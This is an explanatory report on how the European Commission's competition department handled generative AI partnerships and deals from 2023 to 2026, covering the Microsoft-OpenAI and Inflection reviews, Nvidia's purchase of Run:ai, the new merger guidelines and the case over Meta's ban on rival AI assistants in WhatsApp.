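# The European Commission's competition department and generative AI partnerships

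## The Commission's powers over AI deals and its 2024 inquiry

The Directorate-General for Competition (DG COMP) is the European Commission department that enforces European Union competition law. It reviews mergers, investigates cartels and abuses by dominant companies, and polices government subsidies to businesses. Together with the Commission's digital policy department, it also enforces the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a 2022 law that imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms. In late 2023, DG COMP began to examine AI partnerships, in which a large technology company invests in an AI developer without fully taking it over, and usually supplies it with computing power and gains access to its models. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was the best known of these deals.

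The AI Office, another part of the Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act is the EU's 2024 law on the safety of AI and its effects on fundamental rights. The AI Office deals with whether a developer has assessed the dangers of its model, while DG COMP deals with whether a cloud company has shut that developer out of its data centres. Their fields overlap, however, because the Act obliges every provider of a general-purpose model to respect EU copyright law. *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds*, by the DG COMP officials Kowalski, Volpin and Zombori (2024), points out that this obligation is partly meant to stop any provider from gaining an advantage through laxer standards.

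### When a deal counts as a merger

DG COMP's strongest power over deals comes from the EU Merger Regulation (Council of the European Union, *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004*, 2004), which lets the Commission review a merger in advance and, if necessary, block it. Companies must notify the Commission of every deal that qualifies and may not complete it before the Commission clears it, according to the European Commission's *Mergers procedures*. In return, they need no separate filing with national competition authorities, an arrangement that Chambers' *Merger Control 2025*, a guide for practitioners, describes as a "one-stop shop".

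A deal qualifies only if it changes who controls a company and the companies are large enough. Article 3 of the regulation, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*, requires a change of control "on a lasting basis". Control means being able to exercise decisive influence over a company, whether through shares, assets, contracts or "any other means". It does not depend only on the size of a stake, so a minority investor with a veto over the budget may have control while a much larger investor without such rights may not. This broad definition matters for AI because a company can acquire a competitor's business without buying shares, by hiring its staff and licensing its technology.

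The Commission measures size by turnover. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* gives the main thresholds, and Global Competition Review's *EU Merger control Overview* gives the alternative set, which covers somewhat smaller companies with sales in several countries.

| Turnover | Main test | Alternative test |
|---|---|---|
| All the companies together, worldwide | over €5 billion | over €2.5 billion |
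| Each of at least two companies, in the EU | over €250 million | over €100 million |
| All the companies together, in each of at least three member states | no requirement | over €100 million |
| Each of at least two companies, in each of those three states | no requirement | over €25 million |

Neither test covers a deal if each company earns more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. At least two companies must have substantial European sales, so Microsoft's or Amazon's turnover alone cannot bring a deal within the rules. The price of the deal is irrelevant, so an AI developer worth billions can have too little turnover for the Commission to review its sale under these tests.

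Article 22 of the regulation lets a member state ask the Commission to review a merger that falls below the thresholds. According to EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2009)281* (2009), the merger must affect trade between member states and threaten to affect competition significantly in the state that asks. For a time the Commission accepted requests even from states that had no power to review the merger themselves. It used such requests to review gene-sequencing company Illumina's purchase of the cancer-test developer Grail, which it prohibited in September 2022. Chambers' *Merger Control 2025* reports that on 3 September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission could not accept requests from states without jurisdiction over the merger. Some states have jurisdiction over smaller mergers through a call-in power, which lets them demand review of a merger below their ordinary thresholds.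 Italy soon used its call-in power to refer Nvidia's purchase of the start-up Run:ai. The Commission's power to review small AI deals therefore depends on national law.

### Rules on conduct, platforms and subsidies

DG COMP can apply antitrust law to deals that are not mergers. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, unless their benefits outweigh the harm and consumers get a fair share. Article 102 bans companies from abusing a dominant position, for example by refusing to supply rivals. Neither article requires a change of control, so DG COMP can challenge an exclusivity clause in an AI partnership that the merger rules do not cover.

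The drawback of abuse-of-dominance cases is that they can take many years. *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), a note from the European Union to the OECD, describes the Commission's case against the chipmaker Intel. In 2009 the Commission found that Intel had abused its dominance in processors by giving rebates to computer makers that bought all or nearly all their chips from it, and by paying them to delay or cancel products with rival chips. In 2022 the EU's General Court rejected the finding on rebates and annulled the entire fine. The Commission imposed a new fine, for the payments alone, in September 2023, fourteen years after its original decision. AI models go through several generations in that time. The Commission can order interim measures while an investigation runs, as it did against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, but it has seldom done so.

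The DMA avoids much of this delay because it sets duties in advance for gatekeepers, the companies that run important gateways between businesses and their customers. The DMA has no category for generative AI, but Kowalski and colleagues describe two ways it could apply. An AI company may offer a service that the law already lists and grow large enough to be designated a gatekeeper, or an existing gatekeeper may build AI into a listed service, such as a search engine or an operating system, in which case its duties extend to the AI features.

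State aid control applies when governments pay, and member states may support AI infrastructure under existing rules. The EU plans five AI gigafactories, which are computing centres with at least 100,000 advanced AI processors each. It puts the total investment at €20 billion.

Competitors that used software to fix prices or share sensitive data could breach Article 101, but DG COMP left algorithmic pricing out of its generative AI inquiry. The inquiry dealt with competition among those who build and sell the technology.

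### The inquiry opens, January to July 2024

On 9 January 2024 the Commission invited anyone interested to comment by 11 March on competition in generative AI and, in a parallel call, on competition in virtual worlds. In its announcement, which appears in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission launches calls for contributions on competition in virtual worlds*, the Commission also said that it had sent requests for information to several large digital companies, was looking into their agreements with AI developers, and was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI as a merger. The Commission received about 120 contributions on generative AI, most from companies or business representatives.

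In March DG COMP sent formal information requests under the antitrust rules. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commissioner for competition, described the next step at a workshop on 28 June, according to the lawyer Vandenborre's summary, *European Commission Workshop on Competition in Generative AI*. The Commission had read the replies and was asking further questions, including whether exclusivity clauses between large technology companies and start-ups harmed competition. It had also asked about deals to pre-install small AI models on devices. Vestager added that the Commission had looked at one partnership under the merger rules and concluded that it could not review the deal. But she agreed with speakers who thought partnerships were generally good for competition because they give small developers the components they need.

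The panel on generative AI went further and warned that heavy enforcement might deter large companies from making such deals at all. Two of its four speakers worked for companies with a stake in the issue. One was a competition lawyer at Google, and the other was the general counsel of Mistral AI, a French developer with a Microsoft partnership. On a later panel, one speaker proposed that authorities judge AI mergers by a "balance of harms" instead of a "balance of probabilities", so that they could act against a less likely danger if the damage would be great enough. Olivier Guersent, the head of DG COMP, reported that contributors wanted regulation to come neither too early nor too late.

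On 23 July 2024, Vestager and her counterparts at the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, the US Department of Justice and the US Federal Trade Commission issued the *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). It identified three dangers: a few companies could control the scarce inputs that AI needs, established digital companies could extend their power into AI, and large companies could use partnerships and investments to "undermine or coopt" the challengers they fund. The signatories committed to using their powers before such harms became irreversible. They named fair dealing, interoperability and choice as guiding principles, and promised to scrutinise closely any claim that interoperability must reduce privacy or security. The statement created no new powers and left each authority free to decide its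 own cases.

### The policy brief of September 2024

DG COMP published its findings as a policy brief on 19 September 2024. The three officials who wrote it drew on the contributions, the workshop, interviews and ongoing market investigations. The brief is not binding, and the European Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes policy brief on competition in generative AI and virtual worlds* (2024), states that it "does not represent a position taken by the Commission".

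Some lawyers nevertheless read the Commission's brief on generative AI as a signal of enforcement. Hausfeld's *The EC's Competition Policy Brief on competition in Generative AI*, by a law firm that acts for claimants, points to an earlier brief, from May 2024, on agreements between employers not to hire each other's staff. Two months after that brief, the Commission opened its first investigation into such an agreement, between the delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo. One precedent is weak evidence, and officials may have been preparing that case well before the May brief came out.

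Kowalski and colleagues write that a developer needs very large amounts of good data to train a model. Uncertainty over copyright and the price of publishers' licences make that data hard to get, especially for start-ups without a large platform behind them. Most respondents thought that synthetic data, which AI models generate, could not fully replace real data. A developer also needs thousands of specialised chips. At the end of 2023 buyers waited nearly twelve months for an H100, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. By the time of the brief the wait had fallen to three or four months, but one chip still cost up to $30,000 or $40,000. Renting computing capacity from cloud companies was also expensive. Skilled engineers were in short supply, and respondents said that start-ups struggled to match the salaries of large American companies, though they reported little use of clauses that stop engineers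 from changing jobs.

Other barriers resemble those in older digital markets, such as economies of scale and how easily a company with many connected products can add another. One barrier specific to AI is that each answer from a model costs money to produce, on top of the cost of training, which the officials think favours wealthier companies. They are less sure about a second, feedback loops, in which a model with more users improves more through use and so attracts still more users. Cloud customers also find it hard to switch provider because of credits, discounts for committed spending and technical incompatibilities.

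Some developments favoured competition. Companies such as Meta had released models that others could adapt, which lowered the cost of entry, and smaller models had begun to run on phones without a connection to a data centre. But a phone maker can favour one model by preinstalling it, and DG COMP was already examining agreements between Google and manufacturers such as Samsung over Google's Gemini Nano.

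Market power is hard to measure in these markets when many models earn little. The brief therefore suggests alternatives to revenue for calculating market shares: the number of users, downloads, calls from other software, or tokens (the small units of text that a model processes).

The officials then set out five theories of harm, that is, explanations of how conduct or a deal might damage competition:

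1. A large company could keep scarce inputs from its rivals. A dominant company that both runs a cloud service and develops models might refuse to rent computing capacity to competing developers.
2. A company with a powerful model could distort the markets for AI applications. It might tie its search engine to its model, so that consumers had to take both, or display its own model above others on its marketplace.
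3. Competitors could agree to compete less, or exchange confidential information. Two developers might promise not to recruit each other's engineers.
4. A company active at several levels could squeeze its rivals' margins. A cloud provider might charge developers so much for computing, and so little for its own model, that they could not cover their costs.
5. A company could buy a young rival to protect its position. In a "killer" acquisition, as economists commonly use the term, the buyer shuts down the rival's product; in a "reverse killer" acquisition it abandons its own attempt to build one.

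Most of this law is familiar. The Commission had pursued Google for favouring its own shopping service and for tying its apps to Android, and the officials cite both cases as likely models.

In AI partnerships, large companies supply computing capacity at cost and receive access to the start-up's technology and intellectual property. The officials think a partnership without exclusive rights can help competition, while one that concentrates inputs in a few hands or makes the start-up dependent on its backer can harm it. They ask enforcers to weigh efficiencies in each case. Partners may combine skills to produce something neither could make alone, spread expertise across the market, or reduce costs where an input is scarce. Some agreements may also fall under block exemption regulations, which exempt whole categories of agreement from the ban in Article 101. In the OECD note of late 2025,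 the European Union lists investments in small AI developers as a separate risk, alongside margin squeezes and collusion.

Kowalski and colleagues are more definite about acqui-hires, in which a company hires a competitor's key staff instead of buying the competitor. A dominant company that recruits nearly all of a rival's experts may in effect dissolve the rival, and either merger control or antitrust law may apply, depending on the facts. They report that the Commission considered Microsoft's agreements with the start-up Inflection, most of whose employees Microsoft had hired, to be a merger. They also report that the Commission preliminarily concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. The rest of the brief covers virtual worlds, where the officials identified similar concerns about scale, lock-in and large companies that own both the headsets and the platforms.

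### Early action or restraint

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, had urged restraint during the consultation. Its *Comments to the European Commission’s Directorate General for Competition* of March 2024 found no evidence of significant entry barriers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral had built leading models without a social network's user data, Mistral with fewer than 50 employees. ITIF also considered computing affordable, calculating that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on 25,000 chips took about 2,300 hours and cost less than $50 million. It wanted enforcers to act on specific evidence of harm and to use existing laws.

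The calculation is shaky. At a dollar per chip-hour, ITIF's inputs come to $57.5 million, and they leave out salaries and failed experiments. *GenAI and Antitrust*, a 2025 article by Gilbert and Tremolada, cites a reported cost of over $100 million. Both are lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb giving their personal views, and they reach the same conclusion as ITIF about enforcement. ITIF's examples of successful entrants also support its case less than they appear to, since all three had partnerships with large technology companies, and ITIF itself credits Microsoft's funding for OpenAI's GPT-3. The examples show that a start-up can enter with such a partner, but DG COMP was worried about whether it could enter without one or later compete against its partner.

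Gilbert and Tremolada's better argument is about the economics of the technology. Search engines and social networks served extra users at almost no cost and tended towards a single winner. AI developers mostly sell to other businesses and spend money on every answer, so the lawyers expect a single winner to be less likely. The DG COMP officials start from the same running costs but conclude that they favour rich companies. Both effects could be real, because running costs may make a single winner less likely and still leave the market to the handful of companies that can afford them.

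The lawyers also doubt that most AI partnerships give the investor control, and they see no reports of exclusivity in the ones they examine, with Mistral, Anthropic and Inflection. OpenAI fits their argument less well, because the policy brief cites its exclusive computing partnership with Microsoft, announced in 2019, and Vestager's department was asking about exclusivity clauses. When the Commission stopped Booking from buying the flight-booking company eTraveli in 2023, it relied on an "ecosystem" theory of harm, in which a company strengthens its hold on one market by adding a neighbouring service. The officials suggest that this kind of theory may suit AI. Gilbert and Tremolada object that it is poorly defined and hard to test, which is a fair criticism of a theory that could justify blocking a deal.

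Those who favour early action cite the experience of earlier digital markets. Vestager wanted authorities to respond faster than they had to the platforms of the 2000s, Lina Khan of the US Federal Trade Commission spoke of mistakes not to be repeated, and Benoît Cœuré, the head of the French competition authority, called for pre-emptive action. Gilbert and Tremolada reply that nobody knows whether Instagram and WhatsApp would have thrived had Meta not bought them. They prefer the example of the early web, which the US Congress left largely alone until 1996. But that restraint also preceded the concentration that Khan deplored, so the example can support either side. In 2024 the advocates of restraint could fairly say that the authorities had found almost no harm from AI partnerships. The advocates of early action could cite the Intel case to argue that a finding of harm may be of little use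 if it comes a decade late.

Neither camp said much about exploitative abuse, and the policy brief largely omitted it. Article 102 forbids a dominant company to exploit its customers or suppliers through unfair prices or terms, as well as to exclude its rivals. The brief's five theories of harm all concern lost competition between companies. It mentions "unfair trading conditions" only twice in passing, in its part on virtual worlds and in its conclusions, where the phrase appears in a list of practices that shut out competitors. Two months earlier, however, Vestager and colleagues had warned of monopsony power, the power of a dominant buyer, over the writers, publishers and other creators whose work feeds AI models. The brief treats publishers mainly as owners of data whose licences are too expensive for start-ups. Its five risks do not include the possibility that a dominant company might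 take publishers' work on unfair terms or without paying for it.

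## Microsoft's investments and other AI deals under the merger rules, 2023 to 2026

While DG COMP was collecting opinions for its policy brief, it was also checking whether it could review particular deals. Three of the best known were Microsoft's deals with OpenAI, Mistral and Inflection. The Commission reviewed none of them under the merger rules, so it never decided whether they harmed competition.

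### Who controlled OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 and had put in about $13 billion by 2024. OpenAI developed its models in Microsoft's data centres, and Microsoft built them into its own products. When the companies announced a new multi-billion-dollar investment in January 2023, OpenAI said that its non-profit parent would continue to govern it, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU looking at Microsoft’s OpenAI investment* (2024).

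On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, so it could not vote on the dismissal. It offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within days. OpenAI then gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat on the board.

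In her speech to the June 2024 workshop, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reprinted, Vestager said that the new investment and the events of November had led the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. The Commission concluded that Microsoft had not.

The Commission published no reasoned decision, but its conclusion that Microsoft had not acquired control fits the legal test. Control means decisive influence, which usually comes from rights such as the power to appoint most of the board or to veto the choice of senior managers. Microsoft's board observer could not vote, and a board that can dismiss the chief executive without asking the main investor does not appear to be controlled by that investor.

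The way the crisis ended suggests that Microsoft did have some control. OpenAI relied on Microsoft for most of its money and computing, and Microsoft's job offer helped to reverse the board's decision. The Commission's guidance on jurisdiction accepts that economic dependence can amount to control in exceptional cases, where a very important long-term supply contract or loan is combined with structural links between the companies. Someone could have argued that this applied to OpenAI, but control must be lasting. Microsoft had influenced one decision, in an emergency, by threatening to hire the staff, and this gave it no right to decide later ones.

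Malay Mail (2024) and the policy brief both described the Commission's examination as preliminary, so a change in Microsoft's rights could justify another examination. Microsoft gave up its observer's seat in July 2024, less than two weeks after Vestager's speech.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company "material influence" over another's policy, a test that falls well short of control in the EU sense. It can also review a later move from material influence to a stronger form of control. The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and reached its decision in March 2025. It found that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 but had not gained actual control in 2023, so there was no new merger to review. The CMA added that this decision did not mean the partnership was free of competition concerns.

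The British result weakens the idea that the EU needs only a lower threshold for control. Britain's lower threshold did cover the relationship, but by the time anyone applied it, the deal that created the influence was more than four years old.

### The exclusivity clauses

Vestager told the workshop that she was ending the review under the merger rules but that "the story is not over". DG COMP was still asking questions under antitrust law about the exclusivity clauses between Microsoft and OpenAI. Malay Mail reported that the questions went to Microsoft, while Fortune's *EU to grill Microsoft rivals about OpenAI investment* (2024) reported that they went to its rivals. Microsoft welcomed the finding on control and said it would answer any further questions, according to ABC News' *European Union's competition boss signals fresh AI scrutiny for Microsoft-OpenAI deal*.

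The concern was that if OpenAI had to buy all its computing from Microsoft, other cloud companies would lose one of the largest customers in the industry. And if Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was the only one that could offer OpenAI's models, businesses that wanted those models would have a reason to leave other clouds.

The Commission is not known to have opened a formal case over the clauses or to have announced the end of the inquiry. Preliminary inquiries can lapse without a public decision. In the meantime, the companies removed most of the terms DG COMP had asked about. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept a right of first refusal. It gave up that right too in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%. OpenAI promised in return to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services,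 and developers' access to its models stayed exclusive to Azure. In April 2026 the companies agreed that OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider.

OpenAI's demand for computing explains these changes better than DG COMP's questions do, though the questions may have encouraged them. OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft was ready to build, and had signed very large contracts with other suppliers. An antitrust case over the original clauses would now mostly concern past conduct. The Commission's proposal to designate Azure as a gatekeeper under the DMA concerns cloud customers in general.

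### Mistral and Samsung

In February 2024 Microsoft announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral. It invested €15 million, which would convert into shares, and agreed to offer Mistral's models to Azure customers. The Commission said the next day that it would analyse the agreement, but it did not open a formal review. The investment was less than 1% of Mistral's value at the time. In May 2024 the CMA concluded that the investment did not give Microsoft material influence, which is a lower threshold than control under the EU merger rules, so the Commission was unlikely to find control.

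Under an agreement with Google, Samsung installed Google's Gemini Nano model on some of its phones. The deal was not an acquisition, because Google bought no shares in Samsung and gained no say over it. Vestager worried that such arrangements could keep smaller developers from reaching users, and DG COMP sent out questions under the antitrust rules in June 2024. It has announced no formal case on either this agreement or the OpenAI clauses.

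### Inflection and the Illumina judgment

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, an American start-up with a chatbot called Pi, came closest to a takeover. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly for a licence to its models. Inflection continued to exist as a company but stopped competing to build leading models.

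Vestager promised in June 2024 that acqui-hires would not "slip through our merger control rules" if they amounted to mergers. The Commission considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger, but Inflection's turnover was far below the EU thresholds. To review the deal, the Commission therefore needed a member state to refer it under Article 22, and seven states did so.

The Illumina judgment of 3 September 2024 then barred referrals from states whose own merger laws did not cover the deal. The Court of Justice reasoned that companies must be able to tell in advance which authority may review their merger. It also reasoned that the legislators had written Article 22 mainly for states without merger control, not to correct thresholds that had turned out too high. The seven states withdrew their requests over Inflection, and on 18 September the Commission ended its examination without a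 decision.

The CMA agreed that hiring a team and licensing its technology could be a merger, but cleared the deal on 4 September because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Germany's competition authority, which can review some deals on the basis of their price, also thought that the hiring was a merger, but found in November that Inflection had too little business in Germany for it to review the deal. The CMA's decision suggests that the Commission might well have cleared the deal too. DG COMP mainly lost the chance to set a precedent, through a full review, for how EU merger law applies to an acqui-hire.

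### Nvidia, Run:ai and the call-in powers

After the judgment, the Commission began relying on member states with call-in powers to refer deals to it. *Catch me if you can*, by the American law firm Weil, describes this as a quick shift meant to let the Commission keep reviewing small but problematic acquisitions. The first deal referred this way was in AI.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI models, had agreed to buy the Israeli start-up Run:ai for $700 million. Run:ai's software divides a data centre's work among its chips so that fewer sit idle. The start-up's revenues were negligible, according to EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*, and the deal met neither the EU's merger-review thresholds nor Italy's. The Italian authority called the deal in for review and asked the Commission to take over the case, which it agreed to do on 31 October 2024.

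The Commission cleared Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai unconditionally in December, after a first-phase review. It thought Nvidia probably dominated the market for data-centre chips, and considered whether Nvidia might make its chips work badly with software that competed with Run:ai's. It thought Nvidia had neither the ability nor the incentive to do this, because Run:ai had no strong position of its own and customers had alternatives.

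ARTICLE 19, a freedom-of-expression organisation, and other civil society groups had asked for an in-depth investigation. In *European Commission*, its statement on the clearance, ARTICLE 19 argued that Run:ai's software would add another barrier around Nvidia's "chip empire" and leave European AI companies dependent on a single supplier. It wanted the Commission to be ready to prohibit acquisitions or require companies to sell parts of their business.

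Critics who say that the Commission let the AI deals pass are making two complaints, one about the Microsoft deals and one about Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai. The Commission has a strong legal answer to the first, because it cannot prohibit a merger that it has no power to review, as the Illumina judgment confirmed. It had accepted jurisdiction over the Run:ai deal, so there it has to rely on its economic analysis. A prohibition requires evidence that the merger would significantly impede effective competition, and Nvidia's dominance in chips did not prove that owning Run:ai would strengthen that dominance. ARTICLE 19's statement describes a plausible danger, but it does not show that customers lacked other software.

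Nvidia sued even though it had won approval. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-15/25* (2025) summarises its two arguments, which concern only the referral. Nvidia argues that Article 22 does not allow referrals based on loosely defined, discretionary powers that an authority may use after a deal is known, and that such referrals breach the Illumina judgment. It also says Italy's request came too late.

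Chamber of Progress, an American technology lobby, intervened for Nvidia in the case. Norway and eight EU states, including Italy, France and the Netherlands, intervened for the Commission, according to *Nvidia gets backing from Chamber of Progress in EU court battle* (Boyce and Crofts, 2025). At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts, according to *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn’t appeal Italian call-in* (Boyce, 2026). The General Court had not ruled by mid-June 2026.

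The judgment cannot undo the clearance, but it will decide how useful call-in powers are. Weil's *Catch me if you can part II* lists nine member states that have them: Cyprus, Denmark, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia and Sweden. In *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*, Boyce (2026) quotes Geoffrey Gray of the Irish competition authority as saying that nearly all of them except Italy had called in only one merger each. Gray expected another twelve states to gain the power in the coming years. He warned that if Nvidia wins, several national authorities could review the same deal at different times.

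The Commission has since been cautious, and as of spring 2026 it had accepted no other referral based on a call-in power. France, where Mistral is based, has no such power yet, although its competition authority wants one, according to CMS's *The European Competition Network (ECN) supports merger control "call-in" mechanisms*. If a large company bought a small French AI developer, the Commission might need a referral from a country with a call-in power, such as Italy or Denmark, to review the deal.

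An AI deal could also reach the Commission through Luxembourg, the last member state without merger control. In July 2025 the General Court confirmed that such a state may refer any merger that threatens competition on its territory. In principle, that includes an AI deal with effects across Europe. But Weil notes that Luxembourg has shown no wish to refer deals without a clear local connection, and it is preparing a merger law that would close this route.

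Referrals also usually have to come soon after a deal closes. In 2026 the Commission refused a Portuguese request to review a purchase of airport baggage technology because the companies had completed most of the deal a year earlier. Its earlier guidance set the usual limit at six months after completion. A state that gained a call-in power now could therefore hardly use it to reopen Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection.

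The Commission has not needed a referral from Italy to review larger AI infrastructure deals. In February 2026 it unconditionally approved Google's $32 billion purchase of Wiz, a company that protects data and software in the cloud. Google was behind Amazon and Microsoft in cloud computing, and the Commission found that customers would still have other security products to choose from. Nvidia has agreed to pay $12.93 billion for Hugging Face, the main website on which developers share open AI models. That case may be harder, because Hugging Face has far fewer substitutes than Run:ai, which had many. Nvidia has promised to keep Hugging Face open and neutral between makers of hardware. MLex's *Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line* predicts that this promise will be central to any antitrust review.

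### The Merger Guidelines of December 2026

In the same month as the Illumina judgment, Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness that the Commission had requested. The report put new political pressure on merger policy. According to the Dutch law firm De Brauw (2026), it urged the Commission to give proper weight to innovation, future competition, defence and resilience, and to update its merger guidelines. Draghi worried mainly that European companies were too small to compete with American and Chinese ones, while critics of the AI deals feared that American companies were already too large.

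The Commission published draft Merger Guidelines in April 2026 and adopted the final version on 7 December. They replace guidelines from 2004 and 2008 and apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027. They give companies more room to argue that size or joint research will benefit customers, and they give the Commission more ways to argue that a deal will damage future competition. Journalists disagreed about whether the guidelines loosen or tighten the rules. The Brussels Times carried both *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026) and *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) on the same day, and both headlines are accurate.

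Three parts matter most for AI:

- **Killer acquisitions.** The Commission's list of the main changes, which EUbusiness' *EU revises merger guidelines to reflect changing global realities* (2026) reproduces, includes its first guidance on these deals.
- **The "Innovation Shield".** This protects unproblematic deals that involve research projects or innovative start-ups. In the April draft it worked as a near-safe harbour, according to Noerr's *Draft EU merger guidelines*. Whether a deal qualified depended on how the companies' products or research overlapped, on their market shares and on how many independent innovators would remain.
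- **Entrenchment.** Under the April draft, the Commission could object when a dominant company buys something that raises the barriers protecting its position, as Chambers' *Draft merger guidelines out* explains. The Commission's list for the adopted text refers more broadly to updated guidance on market power and on shutting out rivals.

ARTICLE 19's argument about Run:ai was close to an entrenchment theory. A recognised theory would have made that argument easier to present, though the Commission would still have needed evidence that Run:ai's software mattered enough to protect Nvidia. The shield and the guidance on killer acquisitions could conflict, since both concern large companies that buy small innovative ones. If the draft's conditions are kept, the number of remaining innovators will often decide the outcome. The purchase of one of many start-ups that make AI applications should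 pass easily, but the purchase of one of the few developers of leading models should not.

None of this changes which deals the Commission can review. As Pinsent Masons noted of the draft, guidelines explain how the Commission will interpret the EU Merger Regulation but do not amend it, so the definition of control and the turnover thresholds stay the same. If Microsoft repeated its 2023 investment in OpenAI in 2027, the Commission would still find that it had not acquired control, and the new guidelines would make no difference. The draft included a framework for minority shareholdings, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*. That could help the Commission when a company with a stake in one AI developer buys another outright, but a minority stake without control remains outside the merger rules.

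The Commission is in a slightly better position with acqui-hires, because it already regards some of them as mergers and could apply the new guidance once a deal reaches it. The draft guidance also covered harm to workers, for example when a merger leaves specialists with fewer possible employers, which is a concern when one laboratory absorbs another's researchers. But most start-ups in such deals have little turnover, so the Commission would still need a valid referral, and for now whether it can get one depends largely on the Nvidia judgment. The DMA requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned acquisitions in the digital sector, whatever their size, but the Commission may still be unable to review them.

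Antitrust law is the remaining option. In its 2023 Towercast judgment, the Court of Justice allowed authorities to treat a completed merger below the thresholds as a possible abuse of dominance. The French authority imposed the first such fine in November 2025, charging the medical booking company Doctolib €50,000 for buying a competitor seven years earlier. The Commission opened a comparable case in 2024 against Zoetis, an animal-health company that it suspected of buying a competing medicine to end its development. Weil reports that more than two years later, the Commission had announced nothing further.

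## Antitrust cases on WhatsApp and on Google's use of content, 2025 and 2026

Teresa Ribera succeeded Margrethe Vestager as competition commissioner in December 2024. DG COMP had mostly asked whether AI partnerships counted as mergers during Vestager's term, but under Ribera it began to use Article 102, the ban on abuse of dominance, against large companies that control something AI developers need, such as a popular messaging app or a huge library of videos.

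OpenAI had asked for this kind of help in September 2025, when it told EU competition officials at a meeting that it struggled to compete with entrenched companies and asked them to stop large platforms from locking in customers. Press reports said its complaints concerned Google, Apple and Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor.

In March 2026 Ribera said that her department was examining "the entire AI stack", the industry's term for the layers of AI from chips and cloud computing up to models and the products built on them. The Commission's two formal antitrust cases on AI, against Meta and Google, concern the upper layers. Nvidia is in the bottom layer, chips, where the Commission has only asked questions.

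Nvidia confirmed in its February 2024 annual report that EU regulators had asked about its chip sales and how it allocated scarce supply. Vestager said that July that the questions were preliminary. According to Bloomberg, the Commission was informally collecting views on possible abuses in AI chips as early as September 2023. Reuters reported in December 2024 that officials had asked Nvidia's rivals and customers whether it bundled its chips with its other products, which could shut out makers of competing products such as network equipment. The Commission has announced no formal case. Even if Nvidia is dominant, as the Commission thought likely in the Run:ai case, the Commission would still have to prove an abuse.

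### How Meta shut out rival assistants

Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an interface called the WhatsApp for Business API. An airline can use it to answer passengers' questions, and an AI company can use it to let people chat with its assistant. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026) uses the Commission's decision to reconstruct the interface's history. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. The start-up Luzia launched its assistant there in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT followed in late 2024, and Perplexity joined in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge for the assistants' replies to users.

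On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp's interface for businesses. The ban applied immediately to new assistants and from 15 January 2026 to those already on WhatsApp. Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available. An airline could still run a customer-service chatbot, because the ban covered only companies whose main product was the assistant itself.

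The Commission opened a formal investigation on 4 December 2025. It excluded Italy, where the national competition authority already had a case. Before the end of December, that authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy (MLex, 2025), so Meta had to stop in Italy before the ban applied to existing assistants. The ban took effect in the rest of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

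On 9 February 2026 the Commission sent Meta a statement of objections. The Commission's preliminary view was that the ban was illegal, and it warned that it might impose interim measures. Meta replied on 2 March and two days later let the assistants back onto WhatsApp for a fee. Schrepel puts the fee at €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the recipient's country.

Under Meta's fee, an assistant that sent one user ten replies a day would owe roughly €15 to €40 a month for that user, and many people use assistants free of charge. Even a subscription of about €20 a month might not cover the fee, let alone the computing. The Commission therefore had good grounds for treating the fee as another form of the ban, which it did in further objections on 15 April. The European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026) also announced that the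 investigation would now cover Italy.

Meta made one more offer, to restore free access for a month from 13 May while it discussed commitments (promises a company makes to settle a case) with the Commission. They reached no settlement, and on 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access.

### The two-part test

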